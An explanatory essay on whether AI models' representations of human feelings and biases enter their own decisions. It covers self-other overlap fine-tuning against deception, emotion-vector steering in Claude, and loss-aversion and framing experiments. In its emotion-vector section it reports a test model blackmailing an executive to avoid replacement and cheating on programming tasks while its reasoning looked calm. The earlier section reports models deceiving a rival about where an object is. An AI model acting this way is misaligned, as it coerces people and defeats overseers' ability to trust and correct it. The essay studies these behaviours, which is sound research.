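Training reduced the difference between the model's output probabilities for paired prompts. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the object and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The share of deceptive answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, fell from 95.2 to 15.9 percent. The difference in its internal activity between the two kinds of prompt fell by more than half, and its score on a general test of ability hardly changed.

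Carauleanu and colleagues then tried a version that matched the model's internal activity at a single layer, and included larger models in the tests. Mistral's rate of deception, which started lower in this version, fell from 73.6 to 17.3 percent. Gemma 2 27B's fell from 100 to 9.4 percent, and CalmeRys 78B's from 100 to 2.7 percent. Simply asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always reported correctly where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95.2 percent of the time.

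These results show that training a model to process "me" and "him" more alike can change what it chooses. They don't show that such overlap arises by itself, as Millidge claims, or that it would survive if later training rewarded deception. A second experiment comes closer to testing survival. It used two simple agents and two landmarks, one a real goal and the other fake. The blue agent knew which was real, while the red agent didn't and tended to follow blue. Blue received a reward for luring red to the fake landmark. After overlap training, blue behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But the overlap training ran alongside the reward for luring red and continually counteracted it, so the result fits Byrnes's view that overlap needs something to protect it.

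It is also unclear whether the language models acquired anything like a shared motive. A model asked to suggest a room for itself will presumably name the one with the desired object, and training on matched pairs may just have taught it to give Bob the same answer. In one honest answer, Mistral directed Bob to the right room but then described the plastic fork in the other room as "a decoy to mislead others". Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes seemed to invent a justification after the fact. In Gemma, the average difference between self and other didn't change in the layers they had measured in the other two models. They found a drop only when they looked at the attention layers, which makes it harder to be sure that greater overlap caused the honesty.

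Transfer to new situations varied. In the first version, Mistral's deception fell only from 100 to 94.6 percent in a scenario about escaping from a locked room. In the second, it stayed at almost 100 percent in a scenario about a treasure hunt. The two larger models became almost completely honest in both. The team also did not compare its method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, which might have worked just as well. Vaiana replied to critics online that the team had never claimed its method was better than others, only that it reduced deception compared with an untreated model.

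A 2025 post, *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning*, summarises the main results of the same paper. AE Studio says on its website that it doesn't claim the findings extend to all forms of deception or to real-world use.

Bob is a rival, not an imposing agent, and none of the scenarios depended on rank or threats. Still, the method shows how a developer might create a leak by accident. If training brought a model's representation of "the clerk is afraid of the general" closer to its representation of "you are afraid of the general", the model might start to defer to generals itself. Greater overlap between self and other can help by making a model less willing to deceive people, but it does harm if it also passes on their prejudices.

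### Building social drives in on purpose

Byrnes doesn't expect sympathy to appear by default, so he has considered how developers might add it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he attributes much of human decency to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when someone they are dealing with is pleased with them and bad when that person is displeased. The feeling extends to imagined observers, which is why people can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

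Byrnes argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will have no such drive unless programmers write it into the reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. Rewarding good behaviour from outside doesn't have the same effect. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, he expects the robot to learn to be noticed following them. A system rewarded for looking impartial might likewise learn only to look impartial. Language models differ because they show some approval-seeking behaviour through imitating people, but Byrnes leaves open whether this will last as they become more capable.

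*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) takes the idea further, for a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly the way a brain does. Byrnes would include Approval Reward and a second drive, Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. The AI would need concepts that correspond to human emotions and would have to use them when paying attention to people. It would then receive rewards that depended on what it thought those people were feeling. This would deliberately connect the AI's representation of other people's feelings to its own motives, a connection that is unnecessary according to the argument for separation.

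The connection then has to last, and Byrnes sees a dilemma in maintaining it. If the AI keeps updating its reactions from new feedback, it may eventually learn to satisfy the feedback rather than the purpose behind it. If the updates stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions may no longer fit the things they were about. He also doesn't think that stopping the updates makes a system kind. He writes that doing this by itself leads to "things like phobias and risk aversion". A fear of imposing people that no later experience can correct would probably have the same result.

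Approval Reward carries a more direct risk of bias. In Byrnes's account, people most want approval from those they admire and see as important. He says he would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. He also proposes that people want a friend's approval in proportion to how much thinking of that friend stirs them up physically. An imposing person is likely to stir people up more than an unassuming one.

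Byrnes suggests that developers could choose whose approval an AI cares about, though he worries that an AI that mainly sought approval would flatter and deceive to get it. He leans towards giving it a strong dislike of being confused, hoping it would come to take pride in finding the truth and telling people, even when they would rather not hear it. He doesn't expect this plan to succeed, but he thinks it would fail less badly than the alternatives he can think of. A system with that kind of pride might well give the prize to the mumbling researcher. But if developers copied the human drive for approval unchanged, siding with the tall speaker could be rewarding in itself whenever he was watching, and further training on the same reward would never correct it.

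## Why language models are a hard case

The brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind would get its motives from a reward function, and it could use or ignore what it learned about people. Language models learn about people and get much of their own behaviour from the same text, so it is harder to separate their knowledge of human reactions from how they behave.

### From predicting people to choosing

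Suppose that in news stories with sentences like "The committee interviewed both candidates and gave the job to the taller one," the taller candidate gets the job 65 percent of the time. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until it gives "taller" a probability of about 65 percent at that point in the sentence, which is a correct forecast. To produce text, software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the model will write that the taller candidate got the job in about 65 percent of runs. This turns the forecast directly into output, whereas the argument for separation assumed that a forecast can't lead to action without a goal or a value function.

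Now someone describes two candidates to the same model and asks which should get the job. The model uses the same weights to calculate probabilities for the next words, and the software again picks from them. The answer may still differ because the question is different. One network can behave in many ways depending on the context, just as it continues an English text in English and a French one in French.

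Pretraining teaches a model to distinguish whom people choose from who deserves to be chosen only as far as the training text makes that distinction. Most texts in which someone picks a candidate come from people who may have the bias themselves, including people who thought they were judging on merit. A model that perfectly predicted the decisions of well-meaning committees would reproduce any effect that a candidate's height had on those decisions.

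In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When a model observes that the next letter is "a", it learns to output "a" in that context. He argues that brains don't work this way. A person watching someone else learns to predict sights and sounds, and there is no simple way to translate those predictions into the muscle commands needed to act. People do imitate each other, but in his view only because they want to. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model imitates without any such desire. Byrnes adds that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride", since they underlie the behaviour the model learns.

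This is compatible with his case against empathy by default. A language model can learn the behaviour directly by imitation, without value spreading from one concept to another.

Byrnes thinks pretraining accounts for almost all of a language model's competence, and illustrates this with partly invented numbers. An untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1 percent, feedback from people or other models to 1 percent, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30 percent. Pretraining would then have multiplied the chance by 10⁴⁷, and post-training by only 300. He therefore sees post-training mainly as favouring some pretrained patterns over others.

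The example concerns a rare skill. When a model chooses between two finalists, by contrast, both answers are likely from the start, so moving the tall speaker's chance of being chosen from 60 to 50 percent requires only a small adjustment. Post-training could therefore determine how biased a model is even if pretraining supplies nearly all of its abilities. Byrnes also expects imitation to matter less if developers rely more heavily on reinforcement learning.

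### An assistant built from human material

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) compares a language model to a novelist and its assistant persona to one of the novelist's characters. Developers train the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, but they can't specify its behavior in every situation. The model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. If nobody has trained the assistant to deal with a furious general, it may respond much as a helpful person in its training text would.

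Descriptions of AI systems may influence the character too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models can come to behave the way their pretraining text describes AI behaving. It also cites evidence that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Stories about robots that obey anyone in uniform and stories about timid clerks could therefore both shape an assistant's behaviour.

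### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's study by Sofroniew and colleagues is the closest available test of whether a represented feeling can function as a motive. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, since surpassed by newer models. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it read the stories, starting from the 50th token (a word or piece of a word), by which point the emotion should have been clear. To get the vector for "afraid", they took the average activity for stories about fear and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activity that they found in emotionally neutral text.

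Similar emotions had similar vectors. The vectors differed mainly along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues say that much simpler methods might find a similar structure, which makes the result less surprising.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested a related claim using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to appear in similar contexts. Averaging these vectors over each story was enough to identify its emotion from 12 options 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing. The instructions for writing the stories banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, so the stories' ordinary vocabulary evidently gives the emotion away. Researchers' ability to read an emotion from a model's activity is therefore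 weak evidence about what the model does with it.

An experiment with Tylenol is harder to explain by vocabulary, because the user's message stays the same except for the dose they say they have taken. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the "afraid" vector activated more strongly and the "calm" vector less strongly as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. In one version, the user says they feel great and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was still more active in the network's later layers at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The vector therefore seems to track how dangerous the situation is, as well as what people say they feel.

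Sofroniew and colleagues also checked whether the model distinguishes the user's emotions from those of its own reply. They wrote eight messages that call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's, such as one from a user who is relaxed about having chest pains. Vector activity at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with activity just before the reply. Activity just before the reply correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

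The model therefore doesn't simply carry the user's feeling into its own answer, although eight messages are a small sample. But it uses the same vectors for users, fictional characters and the assistant. These vectors represent whichever emotion matters in the current passage rather than continuously tracking anyone's state. Millidge's argument starts from this kind of shared representation. The low correlation between the two turns fits Byrnes's claim that a learner can use the same concept for different people and still treat the cases differently.

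### What steering changed

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues first asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

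They then steered the model while it read half of the activities and left the rest unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50 percent chance of beating another would then have about a 77 percent chance with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering closely matched the original correlations (0.85).

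These effects are large, but the intervention was also strong, since the added vector was half the typical size of the model's activations at those layers. The model also only had to state which activity it preferred, not carry one out.

Another experiment tested a more consequential choice, whether to commit blackmail. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 percent, while steering the other way reduced it to zero. The released version of the model rarely blackmails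 anyone in this test.

Other emotions had more complicated effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail. A vector's effect on a decision can therefore depend on the strength of the steering, and weakening a fear-like state doesn't necessarily make a model behave better.

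The model also cheated more on impossible programming tasks when researchers added the "desperate" vector, and less when they added the "calm" vector. With the "desperate" vector added, its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed while it cheated.

Steering with these vectors can change the model's own choices, but that doesn't show that the model's representation of someone else's emotion normally affects them. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first activated when the model read the executive's anxious emails, and again when it considered its own position. To test for a leak, as in the grant example, researchers would have to keep Alex's situation the same and vary only how desperate the executive sounded, in a version where the executive's feelings had no bearing on what Alex should do.

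### A concept, a situation or a motive

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) accepts that emotion vectors affect behaviour, but denies that steering alone shows that the system has anything like an emotion of its own. Human writing contains a detailed pattern of relations among fear, anger and shame. A model that learns to predict this writing could inherit the pattern without having "an affective economy of its own" (roughly, states that reflect what is at stake for the system itself). Turning up a feature that helps predict text will also change the text the model writes. On this view, turning up "desperate" makes the model write what a desperate character would do, which in Alex's position may be blackmail.

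This explains the steering results well, but the behaviour is still real. Zare's objection rules out a quick inference from "this vector changes choices" to "the system is afraid" or "the system wants something".

Goldenberg and Gross set a stricter standard for calling the vectors functional emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts long enough to shape a whole episode. They argue that Claude's vectors affect its output as any other feature of the context does, without reorganising how it processes information. They also claim that nothing in the model narrows its attention, but this goes beyond the evidence they discuss. A language model performs a fixed sequence of operations, but its internal activity determines how much weight it gives to each earlier word. Steering towards fear could therefore narrow its focus, and researchers would have to measure whether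 it does.

A third possibility is that the vectors represent situations. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model represents features such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, a vector built from emotional stories would partly represent them too. The "desperate" vector might then mean something closer to "an agent with no options left". Its activation would fall when the model found a shortcut, because the model now had an option, and no feeling would need to change.

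Peiris's best evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative ones reduced them. Steering towards the emotion "paranoia" had the same effect as steering towards the personality trait "perfectionist", which makes sense if both put the model in a situation that calls for care. Peiris's example of the "satisfied" vector is less convincing. It rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris considers odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, especially when they don't know the answers are wrong.

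If Peiris is right, steering changes what the model treats as true, and its choice may be reasonable given that mistake. Steering would then be closer to giving the model a false belief than to giving it a motive.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

Zare proposes comparing a real threat to a system's operation with a description of one. One agent could have a tool allowance that actually runs out, while a second agent only reads that its tools are running out. If the real limit changed the first agent's planning in ways that the description didn't change the second's, this would suggest a state tied to the system's own condition. Anthropic has seen the "desperate" vector activate when Claude noticed, late in a programming session, that it was using up its token budget. This doesn't establish such a state, because reading about the budget could have activated the same concept. The test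 is also hard to apply to a model that works only with text, because the model can learn about a real limit only from what it reads or from a failed action.

Zare's second test is to steer a system for a while, stop, and see whether it returns to its usual behaviour in settings that don't repeat the original prompt. Any system might drift back once the steering ends, so researchers would need a comparison system that behaves identically in ordinary tests but acquired that behaviour another way, such as through a prompt. If both systems recovered in the same way, the test would not have revealed a lasting disposition.

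Peiris suggests testing the situational reading by applying both emotion vectors and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many narrower features, to the same episodes. Anthropic analysed some cases of concealment with sparse autoencoders but didn't report emotion vectors for them. If features for concealment were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, the emotion vectors would be missing something important. Researchers could also check whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. If so, desperation is unlikely to start the cheating.

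One could also ask the steered model what it expects to happen, to separate a motive from a false belief. In the earlier contest, fighting was worth 4 to an agent with a 70 percent chance of winning. Suppose steering towards "afraid" lowers the model's estimate of that chance to 60 percent. Fighting is still worth 6 − 4 = 2, so if the model now yields, its lower estimate doesn't explain the choice, and the vector has affected it in some other way. If the model yields only when its estimate falls below 50 percent, a false belief is enough to explain its behaviour. This test is limited because the estimate a model states may not be the one it uses to choose.

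### Where the biases enter

Experiments can show at which stage of training a model's decisions become biased, even if nobody knows what its vectors mean. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been further trained on examples of requests and good responses. They tested for well-known human biases unrelated to imposing agents. One was the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. But when the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000, they tend to choose the larger prize. Another was belief bias, the habit of judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

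Each score is the rate at which a model chose the answer the bias favours when the triggering feature was present, minus the rate when it was absent. A score of 0.67 means the model chose that answer 67 percentage points more often with the feature than without it.

| Bias, before → after tuning | GPT-3 (DaVinci → DaVinci-003) | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
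| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

DaVinci-003 had also received training from human feedback. Results for a third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. Tuning may have created the biases shown in the table, or it may have revealed tendencies that were already there. A model that answered at random would score zero, as an unbiased model would, so the pretrained models may have scored low because they couldn't properly follow the questions.

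Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment to separate these explanations. They tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases. Models tuned on the same data should have similar scores if instruction data creates the biases, whereas models with the same pretrained base should have similar scores, whatever their instruction data, if the biases come from pretraining.

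The pretrained base mattered more than the instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well models fall into groups, grouping them by base scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Two biases also mostly kept their direction when the instruction data changed. After tuning, most models built on T5 showed the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments, while most of those built on OLMo showed the reverse, even when tuned on the same instructions. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers also grouped by base.

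A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a great deal. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The results therefore support the view that tuning mostly develops tendencies already present in the pretrained model, but don't show which texts produced them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) also lists feedback from biased human raters among the causes.

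### Longer reasoning and different rewards

People can sometimes overcome a quick reaction by thinking, so a model might do the same if it reasoned for longer before answering. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 management decisions covering six biases. Seven models from four families gave 12,350 responses, and each reasoning model had a counterpart that answered without extended reasoning. The reasoning models were no less biased on average, scoring 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be chance.

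In Kraishan's test, longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias, though the test covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of reasoning whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. Asking models to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five items that tested for it, but with so few items the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

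Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. For four of the other biases, all seven models leaned the opposite way, though the evidence was statistically reliable only for framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear as gains or as losses. A model that only copied the biases of its training text should not show this reversal. Some part of the models' training, perhaps one meant to make them more careful, must have changed the pattern and made them sensitive to irrelevant details in a new way.

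Developers can also try to train a bias away. One way to keep deference from becoming a habit, suggested earlier, is to include tasks in which the titled person is wrong. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did something similar with claims about what most people think. They gave small Qwen3 models exam questions with added statements such as "90% of people choose X". The majority was right half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. The reward favoured correct answers and penalised following the majority to a wrong one, but gave no bonus for agreeing with a correct majority.

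The training seemed to help with other cues too. When misleading cues pointed to a wrong answer, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.1 to 83.3 percent. Wang and colleagues had never trained it on appeals to authority, such as "Research shows X is correct", but when these supported the wrong answer, its accuracy on a validation set of 246 questions rose from 60.5 to 74.0 percent.

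However, much of this improvement came from answering better in general, since its accuracy with no cue rose from 66.2 to 80.8 percent. A better measure of the cue's influence is the gap in accuracy between when the authority endorses the right answer and when it endorses the wrong one. Before training, this gap was 9.0 points in the larger model and 8.6 in a smaller one with 1.7 billion parameters. After training, it disappeared in the smaller model but grew to 15.4 points in the larger. With so few questions, the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the larger model learned to ignore authority.

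## Whether a bias described in people enters a model's own choices

After training, users can still give a model information about human behaviour, such as survey results, a panel's past votes or a research paper, and then ask it for a decision. Researchers can test whether this information influences the model by changing the description of people's behaviour, keeping the options the same, and checking whether the model's choice moves towards the behaviour described. Existing tests use gambles, budgets and moral dilemmas, so they show when a model copies a described bias but don't measure how strongly a speaker's tallness would influence it.

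### Forecasting people's biased choices

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, the source of the investment problem described earlier, Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur tested whether models can predict where people will be biased. A bot chatted with 1,648 people and then gave each of them one of six choice problems. Three of the problems tested for framing, and 548 people answered one of those. The other 1,100 answered a problem about status quo bias, the tendency to favour whichever option is already in place.

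Some people had an easy chat with yes-or-no questions on topics such as music. Others had a harder chat in which they had to compare and remember several artists whose pay and ratings depended on one another. The harder chat strengthened two of the three framing effects but made no clear difference to status quo bias.

The models received each person's demographic details and chat transcript and were asked to answer as that person. Six problems and two kinds of chat made 12 cases, and in each case people either showed a bias or didn't. When the instructions said only that the model was a participant in a study, GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 of the 12 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 10, but the newer GPT-5 matched them in only 4. Telling the models to be highly susceptible to biases raised GPT-5's score to 8 and lowered GPT-4.1's to 7.

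Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, analyse the same 1,100 status quo participants in more detail, so the paper isn't an independent replication. In one problem, participants divided a road safety budget between car safety and highway safety. After the easy chat, 14 percent chose a 60–40 split when the current split was 50–50, and 51 percent chose it when it was the current split. Again, the GPT-4.1 models reproduced people's biases better than GPT-5 did.

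GPT-4.1 was better at predicting which biases would appear than how strong they would be. In a problem about choosing between two college jobs, the status quo effect after the easy chat was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1, which changed almost all its answers with the label. Pilli and Nallur had set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which exaggerates modest preferences. The models also had little information about the individuals they were imitating. Replacing people's side of the chat with random text made the predictions only slightly worse.

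In these experiments, the models predicted people's choices by playing the participants, so the results don't separate forecasting a choice from making one. GPT-4.1 also matched people in 9 of the 12 cases when it received only the choice problem, with no role or personal details. It may have learned these biases in training, or it may have recognised well-known psychology problems and given the usual human answer. The studies show that a model can reproduce biased choices, but not that its forecast of people causes its own choice.

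### Expecting too much of people

Models can also badly overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had already chosen between gambles. A simple rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is what it would pay on average. People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with people's actual choices at 0.61. When it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the people had chosen.

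Another version of the same experiment asked what "you" would choose, to simulate participants. In this version, GPT-4o's choices correlated with the expected-value rule at 0.90. Its forecasts and choices agreed closely, but neither showed much of the human bias, so there was little bias to carry over from the forecasts to the choices.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. Perfectly logical players would all choose zero, but real people usually don't. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost because they overestimated how logically their opponents would play. The best number in this game depends on what everyone else picks, so a player's forecast of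 other people's mistakes should affect its own choice.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models simulating human business decisions reproduced the direction of people's errors, such as overreacting to news in stable markets, but on average came closer to the best decision than people did. A researcher testing whether a human bias enters a model's own choices therefore has to measure how the model predicts people will behave, since its predictions may not match the bias described in textbooks.

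### Two currencies worth the same

Another approach is to tell the model how people behave. Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih did this in *Mimicry without understanding* with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which are both old models now. Each run was a new conversation, which they call an agent.

The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one. The agents read in their prompt that people nevertheless favoured one of them, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. For half of the agents, the favoured currency was Tanas. The agents then gave their "own preferences" between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, so it always paid 10 units. The sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency.

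When the sure amount was 10, 37.5 percent of agents followed people's preference, taking it in the currency people favoured but not in the other one. When the sure amount was 5, taking it meant giving up half the value, and the share fell to 17.0 percent.

Some of this copying could be sensible. If people will give up 12 Tanas for 11 Tenits, someone with 11 Tenits can make that trade and then exchange the Tanas at the official rate for 12 Tenits, a profit of about 9 percent. That is a reason to take the favoured currency when the amounts are equal, but not to accept 5 units instead of 10, so the 17.0 percent figure is better evidence of bias than the 37.5 percent figure.

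The second study removed even this reason. The agents read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were worth the same. They still favoured Tenits, and they favoured Tanas when the names were swapped in the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih read GPT-4o's explanations and found that every agent had wrongly inferred that people liked one currency better.

The wording may have made that mistake more likely, because both prompts also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". The favoured currency always came first in the description of the lottery, so a tendency to favour whatever comes first could explain part of the effect.

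The paper gives two different figures for the standardised effect in the first study, 0.61 with the main results and 0.82 in the comparison of the two studies. The second study's effect was 0.72. The two studies' effects are broadly similar whichever figure is correct, but the paper leaves it unclear which was larger.

### Copying loss aversion

The remaining studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose a coin toss pays $6 on tails and costs $5 on heads. On average it is worth 3 − 2.50 = $0.50, so someone who cares only about the average should accept. Someone who counts each dollar lost as 1.5 dollars values it at 3 − 3.75 = −$0.75 and refuses. That person's loss aversion coefficient is 1.5, and a coefficient of 1 means losses and gains count equally. Researchers disagree about whether people are loss averse on average.

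Yechiam and Tarabeih offered the models coin tosses that always paid $6 for a win but had different losses. They estimated each agent's coefficient from the largest loss it accepted and the smallest it refused. If an agent accepted a $4 loss but refused a $5 loss, its coefficient was the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

This method can't measure small biases precisely. An agent that accepted every bet with a positive average payoff and refused the even bet, $6 against $6, would get a coefficient of (6/5 + 6/6)/2 = 1.10. If it accepted the even bet and refused the bet with a $7 loss, it would get 0.93. A coefficient between 0.93 and 1.10 is therefore compatible with no loss aversion.

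In the third study, the agents first read about an invented experiment with the same bets. In one version, most people refused any bet with a loss of $4 or more. In the other, most people accepted every bet up to and including the even bet, which Yechiam and Tarabeih call gain seeking. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. The agents then decided whether to accept each bet.

Both models were more loss averse after reading about loss-averse people, and the number of people in the experiment they read about made almost no difference. For GPT-4o, the average coefficient after the loss-averse version was 1.257 with the large sample and 1.218 with the small one. For Qwen, it was 1.742 with both. A result of 60 percent among 43 people could easily be due to chance, so an agent trying to learn about people in general should have trusted the small experiment less. Even perfect knowledge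 of other people's preferences gives an agent no reason to turn down a good bet.

The fourth study used real research. The agents read the title and abstract of one of three reviews of earlier experiments, which reported average loss-aversion coefficients of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. Without a paper, GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.09, about what choosing by expected value would produce. When it read the abstract reporting strong loss aversion, its coefficient rose to 1.79, close to the 1.75 of an agent that refuses to risk $4 to win $6, a bet worth $1 on average. GPT-4o copied the bias even though the paper described it as a bias. With the full paper instead of the abstract, its coefficient was 1.52.

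The table compares the coefficients in the descriptions with those of the models. For the third study, the figures for people come from the majority's choices in the large-sample version. Each percentage is the share of the difference between two descriptions that also appeared in the model's choices.

| Description the model read | People | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment, loss-averse people | 1.75 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
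| Invented experiment, gain-seeking people | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| *Share of the difference copied* | | 23% | 98% |
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| *Share of the difference copied* | | 83% | 14% |

These shares are only a rough substitute for the measure of leak from the grant example, because Yechiam and Tarabeih never asked the models for forecasts.

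In one study, Qwen reproduced the majority's choices almost exactly when the prompt listed them for the same bets, but in the other it barely reacted to an abstract. GPT-4o did the opposite. Neither model had a fixed tendency to copy people, so the form of the prompt must have mattered a great deal.

### Whether the models were making their own decisions

The prompt in the fourth study began, "Answer the following questions using *only* the information provided below." It then gave the abstract and asked whether the agent would accept each bet. An abstract on loss aversion describes how people choose, but gives no reason to accept or refuse a particular coin toss. A model that followed the instruction might reasonably have answered as the people in the paper would. In that case, it would have been enacting or forecasting human choices, and the result wouldn't show that the bias had leaked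 into its own.

The agents that read no paper didn't receive this instruction. The rise from 1.09 to 1.79 therefore combines the effect of the abstract with the effect of being told to rely on it. Comparing two abstracts under the same instruction avoids this problem, and GPT-4o's coefficient still differed greatly, at 1.04 with one and 1.79 with the other. But this comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o treated the question as one about its own choice.

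A model can identify the option it would otherwise choose and still choose differently to play a role. In one example from *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a model concludes in its written reasoning that it should gamble based on expected value, but then decides to avoid gambles because the user wants it to show fear. Anyone who saw only the final choices would think the instruction had made the model prefer safety.

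The third study is less open to this objection, because its agents weren't told to rely on the text. GPT-4o's coefficient rose only from 1.07 to 1.26 there. Qwen's rose from 0.94 to 1.74, but its close match with the majority suggests that it may have treated the task as a continuation of the experiment it had just read about. In the first study, agents were asked most clearly for their own preferences, and copying meant giving up money. The agents that gave up half their money are the best evidence that a described preference entered the models' own choices.

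A clearer test would tell the model that the results describe other people and that it should decide for itself. This may help, since Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments designed to detect human biases and found that asking for rational decisions reduced the biases. If a bias disappears after such a request, the original prompt may not have made clear what kind of answer the user wanted.

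### Asking for a forecast and a choice

Researchers can separate forecasts from choices more directly by asking the same model for both. The closest test is *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, such as fraud, burglary or an assault ranging from a shove to a beating that broke bones. The offender was anyone from a stranger to a close relative of the witness. The models had to answer three questions in separate prompts: whether it was right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" Each question had 432 prompts, and each prompt ran three times.

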